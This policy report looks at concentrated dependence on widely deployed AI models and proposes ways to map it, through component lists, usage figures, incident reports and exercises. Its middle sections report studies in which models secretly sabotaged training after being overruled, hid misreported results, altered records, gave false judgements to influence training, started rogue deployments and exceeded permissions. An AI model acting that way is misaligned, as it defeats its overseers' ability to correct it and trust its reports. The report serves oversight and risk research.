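Power to tilt is the ability to push many decisions slightly in one direction. A model can have this power if people usually follow its advice, even if it doesn't control money or equipment. Suppose 500 banks use one model to summarise loan files, and each bank decides 2,000 applications a year and normally approves half. If slightly unfavourable summaries lowered the approval rate by one percentage point, each bank would refuse about 20 more applicants a year. A bank's yearly number of refusals already has a standard deviation of about 22, so its staff would have little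 reason to be suspicious.

Together, the 500 banks would refuse 10,000 more people. The standard deviation of their combined total is only 500, so the change would stand out to anyone with all the figures. They would still have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a recession.

The last kind of leverage is protection from being switched off. Any model that is hard to do without has this protection, including a well-behaved one. At Fenmoor, it grew when nine fraud analysts moved to other work. It makes the other kinds of leverage more dangerous, because a model has longer to do harm when operators are slow to remove it.

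### One hundred deployments out of 10,000

Suppose a model family has 10,000 deployments. In 9,900 of them, it drafts text, searches documents or does other work that people could manage without for a while. In the other 100, it can interrupt an essential service, for example by blocking payments or changing the chlorine dose at a waterworks.

The model's direct power to disrupt essential services comes from the critical permission granted by 100 operators, and it would disappear if they withdrew that permission, even if all 10,000 customers kept using the model. Losing the other 9,900 customers to another developer would remove 99 per cent of the model's deployments but none of that power.

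Judging models by their number of users can therefore direct attention to the wrong one. Suppose one model has 9,000 deployments, 10 of them critical, and another has 1,000 deployments, 90 of them critical. The second could interrupt nine times as many critical services, even though it has one-ninth as many users. Random inspections would not reliably find the critical deployments either. An inspector who checked 100 of these 10,000 deployments at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no critical ones.

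The 100 critical deployments would also be more dangerous if all were in one region, because neighbouring services could not step in for one another. The number of users is a better guide to the model's power to tilt decisions, because that harm grows with the number of decisions it influences.

### Misbehaviour in simulations

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up a 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models from several developers took harmful actions in invented scenarios, including blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

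For the follow-up, the researchers invented new workplaces and looked for ways that models from six developers might misbehave in them. In one scenario, an agent was the main research assistant on a project at an AI company. The team planned to train a model in a way that would reduce its ability to report on its own internal states. The agent's records showed that it had objected, and that the project lead had overruled it and restricted its permission to post in the team's discussion channel.

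The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and used another model to classify what happened. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. In one run, it replaced the data for the planned change with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but made none of the changes the team wanted. Gemini reported success and disclosed the substitution only when the project lead asked direct questions.

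Of the eleven models, only Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, interfered secretly, and it did so in one run. Many of the others interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made unauthorised changes in 13 runs and told the team each time.

These figures do not show how often agents sabotage real work. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce misbehaviour, and they developed this one mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of Gemini's runs, its output also mentioned that the situation might be a test. Even a model that never sabotaged the work in 20 runs could have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

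### Incidents and developers' own assessments

Some misbehaviour has affected real people and systems. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, to pressure him into reversing his rejection of its code. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing, involving Claude Mythos 5. In all four testing incidents, the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. The incidents show that models can exceed their permissions outside a simulation. The argument about embedding depends on a model having a lasting aim that it would pursue across different jobs, and the incidents don't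 show that any model has one.

Anthropic has rated the risk from its own models since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 the company rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In August it raised its general rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

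Those ratings depend heavily on whether Anthropic would notice a problem. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this were wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that this is probably true for now but doubts Anthropic's monitoring. Models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

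The assessments also concentrate on a few places where a model could do exceptional damage. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. Six involve things such as safety research, hidden flaws in code and copies of the model running without permission. The other two are sabotaging research at other AI developers and sabotaging decisions in major governments. None of the eight is specifically about a model that works in hundreds of hospitals, banks and utilities at once, so a low risk rating is weaker evidence about that case.

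### What copies have in common

Copies of one model version start with the same weights, so a flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them. Ordinary errors are often correlated even between different models. But identical copies don't always do the same thing in the same situation. In the simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage in 11 runs, disclosed it in eight and did not interfere in one.

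OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved even less consistently. Lynch and colleagues had it assist a fictional company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In 13 of 20 runs, it altered or created records to hide evidence. In another run, it contacted a lawyer and warned the investors, against the founder's wishes. Copies with the same dispositions could therefore work against one another.

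The protection this variation gives depends on how many copies must commit sabotage to cause harm. Suppose ten copies act independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of sabotage, Gemini's rate in the scenario. The chance that all ten commit sabotage is about 0.25 per cent, so a service with ten safeguards, each run by a different copy, would almost certainly keep at least one. But if ten towns each depended on one copy, at least one town would almost certainly be sabotaged, with a probability above 99.9 per cent.

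The safeguards would also have to fail independently, as Dung and Mai point out for layered protection in general. A reviewer from the same model family as Fenmoor's fraud agent might share the disposition that led the agent to break a rule, and so excuse the violation.

### Acting together without talking

Copies might coordinate by exchanging messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Those agents all belonged to one developer and were in the same evaluation. Copies at a bank, a hospital and a waterworks would have different tasks and usually no shared memory, so they would find it much harder to coordinate by message.

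Copies can also act alike without exchanging anything, if they respond the same way to the same cue. Lynch and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a system for watching citizens. Each judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. Every judgement was a separate request, so the copies had no contact with one another.

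The cue was one sentence about how the developer would use the answers. When the stated use meant that a correct answer would help train future models not to refuse, five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62 to 86 per cent of requests. When the researchers changed the sentence so that the wrong answer would have that effect, the rate of wrong answers fell from 86 to 17 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and from 74 to 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

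In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged that Sonnet had refused and then chose the false answer because of its effect on training. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the Claude models' rates of false answers to between 7 and 23 per cent, although several then often refused to answer in the required form. Another version let the judges formally decline to answer. The Claude judges declined in most of their responses, but several models still gave false answers, up to 27 per cent of the time in Sonnet's case.

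This is the best evidence here for power to tilt, because developers use such judgements to decide what to train on and which actions to investigate. It also weakens the objection that copies without shared memory can't act together. But many people would sympathise with refusals to help with mass surveillance, and every judge received the cue in its instructions. To act together harmfully, the copies would need a harmful disposition and a cue that reached many organisations. A public event such as a war could reach them all, but nobody has shown that a deployed model would respond to one in this way.

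The lack of an overall picture would hamper a misaligned model too. A copy at Fenmoor receives the bank's fraud alerts but not a list of the services that other copies could interrupt. Without that list, it could still follow a tendency it shares with other copies, but it would have trouble judging whether enough of them were in a position to make a joint action succeed.

### Narrow permissions and different suppliers

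Narrow permissions are a strong safeguard against disruption, because an agent that can only read files can't stop a payment system. They are also still common. Few of the UK financial firms surveyed in 2026 had given agents broad autonomy, and infrastructure operators' documented uses of language models are mostly in offices. So there are probably few critical permissions today, although nobody has counted them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition is a reason to expect the number to grow.

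Restricting an agent's permissions helps only if the restrictions cover the access it could misuse. In the sabotage scenario, the project lead restricted the agent's ability to post messages, but the agent could still change the files it needed for its job, and it used that access to interfere. Narrow permissions also do little to stop an agent from tilting people's decisions, because an agent that writes summaries for loan officers, for example, already has all the access it would need.

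Using several developers' models would limit how many deployments one flaw could affect. If five developers each supplied 20 of the 100 critical deployments, a flaw confined to one developer's models could affect at most 20. The experiments give some support for this precaution. Almost all the secret sabotage came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in the main judging test, models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave the wrong answer in only 1 to 14 per cent of requests. But the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to defend, so other developers' models might do worse on subjects where they have stronger preferences.

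Using different versions of one developer's model is a less dependable precaution. When acting as judges, all five Claude versions showed the same tendency, but in the sabotage scenario Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in two. A buyer can't tell from version numbers which dispositions have changed. Two product names may also refer to the same model, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

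### Why operators might hesitate

Suppose 100 banks use the same model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a worrying report about it is correct. Removing the model would cost each bank $2 million. If the report is correct, keeping it would cost each bank $10 million. A bank that considers only its own losses keeps the model, because the expected loss from keeping it is $500,000, which is less than the $2 million cost of removing it.

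Suppose the total damage, including harm to customers and other businesses, would be $10 billion if the report is correct and all the banks keep the model. The expected damage is then $500 million, while removing the model everywhere would cost $200 million. The banks should remove it, but none has enough reason to do so alone, and this protects the model even if it never threatens or deceives anyone.

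Recent removals give this premise only limited support. US agencies easily replaced Claude in chatbots and coding tools in 2026, but the Defense Department, which used it for more sensitive work, gave its offices six months to remove it. There is no public case of an operator seriously suspecting that a model was misaligned but keeping it because removal was too expensive.

A misaligned system might also actively try to avoid removal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially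 more robust within months. The four companies gave METR unusual access, but any of them could have withdrawn without public notice, and they could redact confidential information. METR studied agents inside the companies that developed them, so its conclusion may not hold for copies used by customers.

### Who controls the switch

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every customer, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in a single evening. This is a strong objection to the idea that a misaligned model could make itself impossible to remove. Central withdrawal works even if some banks are unwilling to act and nobody has a complete list of users.

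Withdrawing the model works only if someone notices the problem, and it doesn't reach open-weight copies or rogue deployments that the developer doesn't know about. Withdrawal can also cause the failure it is meant to prevent. If the 100 critical services had no fallback, switching off the model would interrupt all of them on the same day. A developer might hesitate for that reason, as its customers would, or it might not know that the fallbacks were missing and do more damage by withdrawing the model than the model had done.

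The switch also gives its owner much of the leverage that people fear a misaligned system would have. A company, or a government able to give it orders, could threaten to cut off customers that depend on a model, even if the model behaves well. The British MPs who worry about American cloud companies are concerned about this kind of power. Letting each operator decide whether to remove the model would spread the power more widely, but banks would again wait because none has enough reason to act alone.

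A narrower switch would reduce both dangers. In an emergency, the developer or a public authority could suspend the model's permission to take critical actions while letting it continue to draft and search. In the imagined case, 100 operators would need to change to manual work and the other 9,900 could carry on. But whoever gave the order would need to know which 100 deployments were critical and whether each had enough people to take over.

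## Proposals for a picture of AI dependence across sectors

To suspend a model's critical permissions while leaving its other work running, a public authority would need to know where those permissions are. Financial supervisors, federal agencies and insurers each have part of this information. Four proposals would add to it: lists of the components in AI products, usage figures from the companies that run models, incident reports, and exercises that simulate the failure of a major model.

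### The smallest useful record

An official would need seven facts about each AI product to trace a failed model to the services that depend on it. The table gives these facts for Fenmoor Bank's fraud agent, with some new invented details.

| Field | Entry for the fraud agent | What Fenmoor would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Sorts 900 payment alerts a day | Which work depends on the model | How many other banks use it for the same work |
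| Model and version | The developer's name for the model, with its release number | That three other products use the same model | Whether a different model would make the same mistakes |
| Route of supply | Fraud vendor, agent platform, cloud company, developer | Who has to pass on a warning | What the developer itself depends on |
| Permissions held | Can block or release payments | That a fault could interrupt a service | How carefully staff check its decisions |
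| Harm if it stops or errs | Blocked or unchecked payments within hours; stolen money if it clears the wrong alerts | The bank's own loss, L | The wider damage, K |
| Fallback | Three analysts and the vendor's reserve agent | Whether the reserve agent runs on the same model | Whether other banks count on the same help |
| Time needed to switch | Six weeks, untested | How long the analysts would have to cope | Whether the backup developer could take every bank at once |

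Fenmoor's staff could describe the workflow, permissions and harm, but they would need the vendor's help with the other four fields. The record would be useful even if nobody outside the bank read it. If one analyst can check 75 alerts a day, the three who remain can check 225, which leaves 675 unchecked. The head of fraud would learn of this shortfall before an outage.

Most of the last column depends on records from other organisations. If hospitals and water companies filled in the same fields, an official could search for a model's name and sort the results by harm and switching time. The record leaves out prices, prompts and contract terms, so it is short and of limited interest to a competitor.

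### Component lists for AI products

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for products that contain that component. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) extended the idea to AI. Its guidance describes 50 pieces of information, including each model's name, version and producer, and the outside services a product calls. If Fenmoor's vendors all supplied this information, the bank could find the shared model by comparing their files.

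Matching the entries might still take some work. The guidance includes a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from a model's files, and matching hashes would show that two products use exactly the same model. But a vendor that uses a hosted model never receives the files, so it would have to mark the hash as unknown. Officials would then have to rely on names, which vendors may abbreviate differently.

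In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose a shorter list that records a model's supplier separately from the organisation that created it. For Fenmoor's loan software, the supplier is the cloud company and the creator is the developer, whose name is missing from the vendor's documents.

According to ANSSI's *A look back at the plenary meeting of the working group*, the G7 guidance is voluntary and the group's work continues. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list of "minimum elements" that nobody has to meet can't serve as a minimum. They also find entries such as "security controls" too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) identifies incompatible standards as one of the most persistent barriers to using such lists widely, and mentions the cost of keeping them up to date.

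CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners from 13 other countries updated their general guidance in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) creates no new requirements and adds no fields for AI, although it refers readers to the G7 list. Under the guidance, vendors should distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. Fenmoor could then tell whether to press its vendor for an answer or ask suppliers further up the chain.

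The main objection to component lists is that they describe what a product contains, not what it does for a customer. Fenmoor's list would have been the same before and after nine analysts moved to other work. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) similarly points out that an ordinary SBOM records an agent's software but not what the agent has authority to do. The G7 group considered adding an AI system's level of autonomy, which would have helped with the permissions field, but decided against a separate entry.

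Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and large customers could begin by demanding only that vendors know what is in their products and answer questions about it, even before everyone agrees on a format for component lists. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of third-party software components in certain systems. But if vendors keep the lists to themselves, customers have to trust that the lists exist and are good enough. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want this demand to lead to full component lists on a fixed timetable.

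### Usage figures from the companies that run models

Component lists would not show how much each sector uses a model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments get this information from model hosts, the developers or cloud companies whose computers run the models. Hosts would report totals such as the number of requests from each industry and region, and the model's monthly minutes of downtime. Companies that build applications would report what people use those applications for and how far the AI can use other tools, which would give a rough idea of its permissions.

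The researchers point to two British precedents. The Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Financial Conduct Authority monitors how often payment services are available. Hosts could report voluntarily at first, but those that agreed might not be typical. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the statistics office require businesses to answer certain surveys.

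The proposal does not appear to have been implemented. The closest existing example for AI is the US Census Bureau's business survey, which collects information from businesses that use AI rather than from hosts.

Industry totals could mislead if a host classified customers by who owns the account. Requests from Fenmoor's customer chat would then count as use by the software industry, because the chat vendor owns the account. To correct this, the vendor would have to report how many of its own customers are banks.

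Adding up vendors' reports would not show how many banks depend on a model, because a bank may use more than one vendor. If three vendors each report 40 banks, the total could be from 40, if they all serve the same banks, to 120, if none overlap. A public body could count each bank once if vendors gave it their customers' company registration numbers in confidence. But vendors would then be disclosing their customer lists, which are more sensitive than totals.

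Stein and colleagues acknowledge that even totals could help competitors by revealing which industries a company has not yet reached, though they add that publishing some data may also encourage useful competition. Their other concerns include who would pay and users' privacy, which matters most if governments collect conversations. The larger weakness for measuring dependence is that the volume of requests and a customer's spending are both poor guides to harm.

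### Whether an incident report names the model

Incident reports from two organisations could show that the same model failed at both, provided both reports name it. European law has separate reporting schemes for high-risk AI products and for the most capable general-purpose models.

The draft form for products, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has no field for an underlying general-purpose model. Its "Model" field appears beside the catalogue, serial and batch numbers, so it seems to mean the model of the product, as it would for a medical device. A provider could mention the underlying model in its description of the cause, but an official would have to read every description to find it. If a waterworks and a hospital reported faults in two products that run on the same underlying model, the forms would list different product names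 and manufacturers, and the reports might go to authorities in different countries.

The European Commission originally said this reporting duty would start in August 2026, but the AI Act's main rules for high-risk infrastructure products now apply from December 2027. The form could still include a field for the underlying model and its version, and allow "unknown" as an answer. Frequent "unknown" answers would show regulators where providers couldn't trace their suppliers.

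Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a different form for reporting serious incidents, which the Commission published in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer's report would presumably identify the model, but the developer may not know which products and services the fault reached. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

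*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include certain thefts of model weights, but probably not ordinary outages. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to name the model, although the description may include the name. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year, but a hospital could not use it to find out quickly whether the model it relies on was at fault.

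The European Commission wants European reporting of AI incidents to match the Common Reporting Framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wherever possible, according to the law firm Freshfields. Common reporting fields would make it easier to compare incidents across countries. They would help identify models shared by different products only if they covered the model inside each product as well as the product itself.

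The main objection to relying on these schemes is that reports arrive only after harm has occurred, and only if someone notices the harm and considers it serious. If an update made Fenmoor's fraud agent slightly less accurate, the bank might never file a report. Incident reports are therefore more useful for checking a map of dependence than for making one.

### Exercises that take a model away

An exercise can test an organisation's fallback and the time it needs to switch, both of which the organisation may only have guessed. Suppose ten banks, six hospitals and four water companies simulate three days without a widely used model. Each has a written plan to move to a model from the same second developer, but that developer can take only eight new customers. Each plan would pass if reviewed alone, yet 12 of the 20 organisations would have no model. The exercise would also show whether several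 of them had planned to hire the same temporary staff.

A corrupted model needs a different exercise, because nobody announces that it has failed. The organisers could give staff old cases in a copy of the normal system, add some wrong answers to the tool's output and measure how long it takes someone to stop using it. They could then check whether that person knew whom to warn, and whether the warning reached the other organisations.

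In finance, the UK's Treasury Committee and the Bank of England both see value in testing how firms would cope with AI shocks. A test limited to banks would not show that hospitals needed the same backup as the banks, so a government department would have to bring the sectors together.

The usual objections to exercises are that they take staff away from their normal work and that the results depend on how realistic the scenario is. A harder problem is deciding whom to invite. Fenmoor would not come to an exercise about a model it did not know it used. Its vendors could disconnect the model from test copies of their products for an hour. If a product stopped working, the bank would learn of a dependence missing from its files.

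### An early public map

Researchers have also tried to map AI dependence from public information. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) linked datasets, models and applications by their dependencies. One link showed that Microsoft's Bing search engine relied on GPT-4. By 16 March 2023, the map had 356 links connecting 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations.

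Bommasani and colleagues hoped that a community of users would maintain their map. It is unclear whether anyone still does, and the 2023 figures are too old to show today's dependence. The later supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues is much larger, but neither map would include the private contract that connects Fenmoor's fraud vendor to its agent platform.

### Objections to a register

A register that combined all this information could help attackers choose targets, as a full federal inventory could. A public body could restrict access and publish only totals, but a restricted database can still leak. Leaving the detailed records with the organisations or their regulators would be safer, with only a central index listing each model's name and the regulators to contact.

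Officials could instead keep no records and ask companies for information when a model failed. This would give an attacker less to steal, but it would be slow. If each company took two days to answer, a question about Fenmoor's fraud agent would take six days to pass through the vendor, the agent platform and the cloud company.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to the seven fields than to a full component list. Friedman and Leiserson note that many large developers treat their training data as a trade secret, but the record does not require that information. A vendor may still want to hide which model it uses, for instance because customers who knew might buy directly from the developer. In that case, it could give the model's name to a public body in confidence. However, Stein and colleagues warn that complete confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public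 safety in other industries.

Old entries are a more serious problem. Suppose each of Fenmoor's four products changes its model or version twice a year on average, at random times. After six months, each entry would have a 37 per cent chance of still being right, and the chance that all four were right would be less than 2 per cent. With monthly updates, the chance that all four were right just before an update would be about 51 per cent. Vendors could improve on this by automatically sending a notice whenever they changed a model. CISA's guidance allows for something similar, since software can fetch a current component list directly from a vendor's system. The bank would still have to update its own fields when analysts moved or the agent gained a permission.

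Small firms would find a full register burdensome, and most of their entries would be of little use in an emergency. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a model and 100 of them use it for critical work. If each record takes two hours, registering them all would take 20,000 hours. Asking every organisation a five-minute question to identify critical uses, then collecting full records from only those 100, would take about 1,030 hours. The threshold for a full record should depend on potential harm, not firm size, because a small payment company can be essential to a whole region. Vendors could also fill in the model and route once for all their customers.

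The threshold would miss many minor uses that add up, such as slightly unfavourable loan summaries at 500 banks. Aggregate usage figures would help more in such cases, so the two proposals partly cover each other's gaps.

### Who could hold the record

Several existing bodies could hold part of the record, but each would need additional legal powers.

| Body | What it can already obtain | What it would lack |
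|---|---|---|
| CISA | Information that operators and vendors volunteer | Power to make private operators report their models and fallbacks |
| The EU's AI Office | Incident reports from developers of models with systemic risk | Power to make banks and hospitals report their fallbacks |
| The UK's Office for National Statistics | Answers to compulsory business surveys | Power to make an operator keep a fallback or a supplier fix a fault |
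| UK financial regulators | Information from banks and from suppliers the Treasury has designated | Authority over hospitals, waterworks and suppliers the Treasury has not designated |
| Financial Stability Board | Findings that national authorities share | Power to bind anyone |

A statistics office has experience collecting confidential figures but isn't set up to phone 100 operators during an outage. CISA already advises infrastructure operators, which is closer to that kind of work.

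Sector regulators probably have the best chance of getting accurate records, because they know which services are critical and can check the answers they receive. The Financial Stability Board has encouraged financial authorities to share more data with other authorities in their own countries. A central index would need regulators for health, energy and water to share data too, and some of them would need new legal permission to pass on confidential information.

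Somebody would also need the power to make every company in a supply chain name the model it uses, even to an authority that doesn't normally regulate that company. Without that power, Fenmoor's entry for the fraud agent would list the agent platform but not the model behind it.
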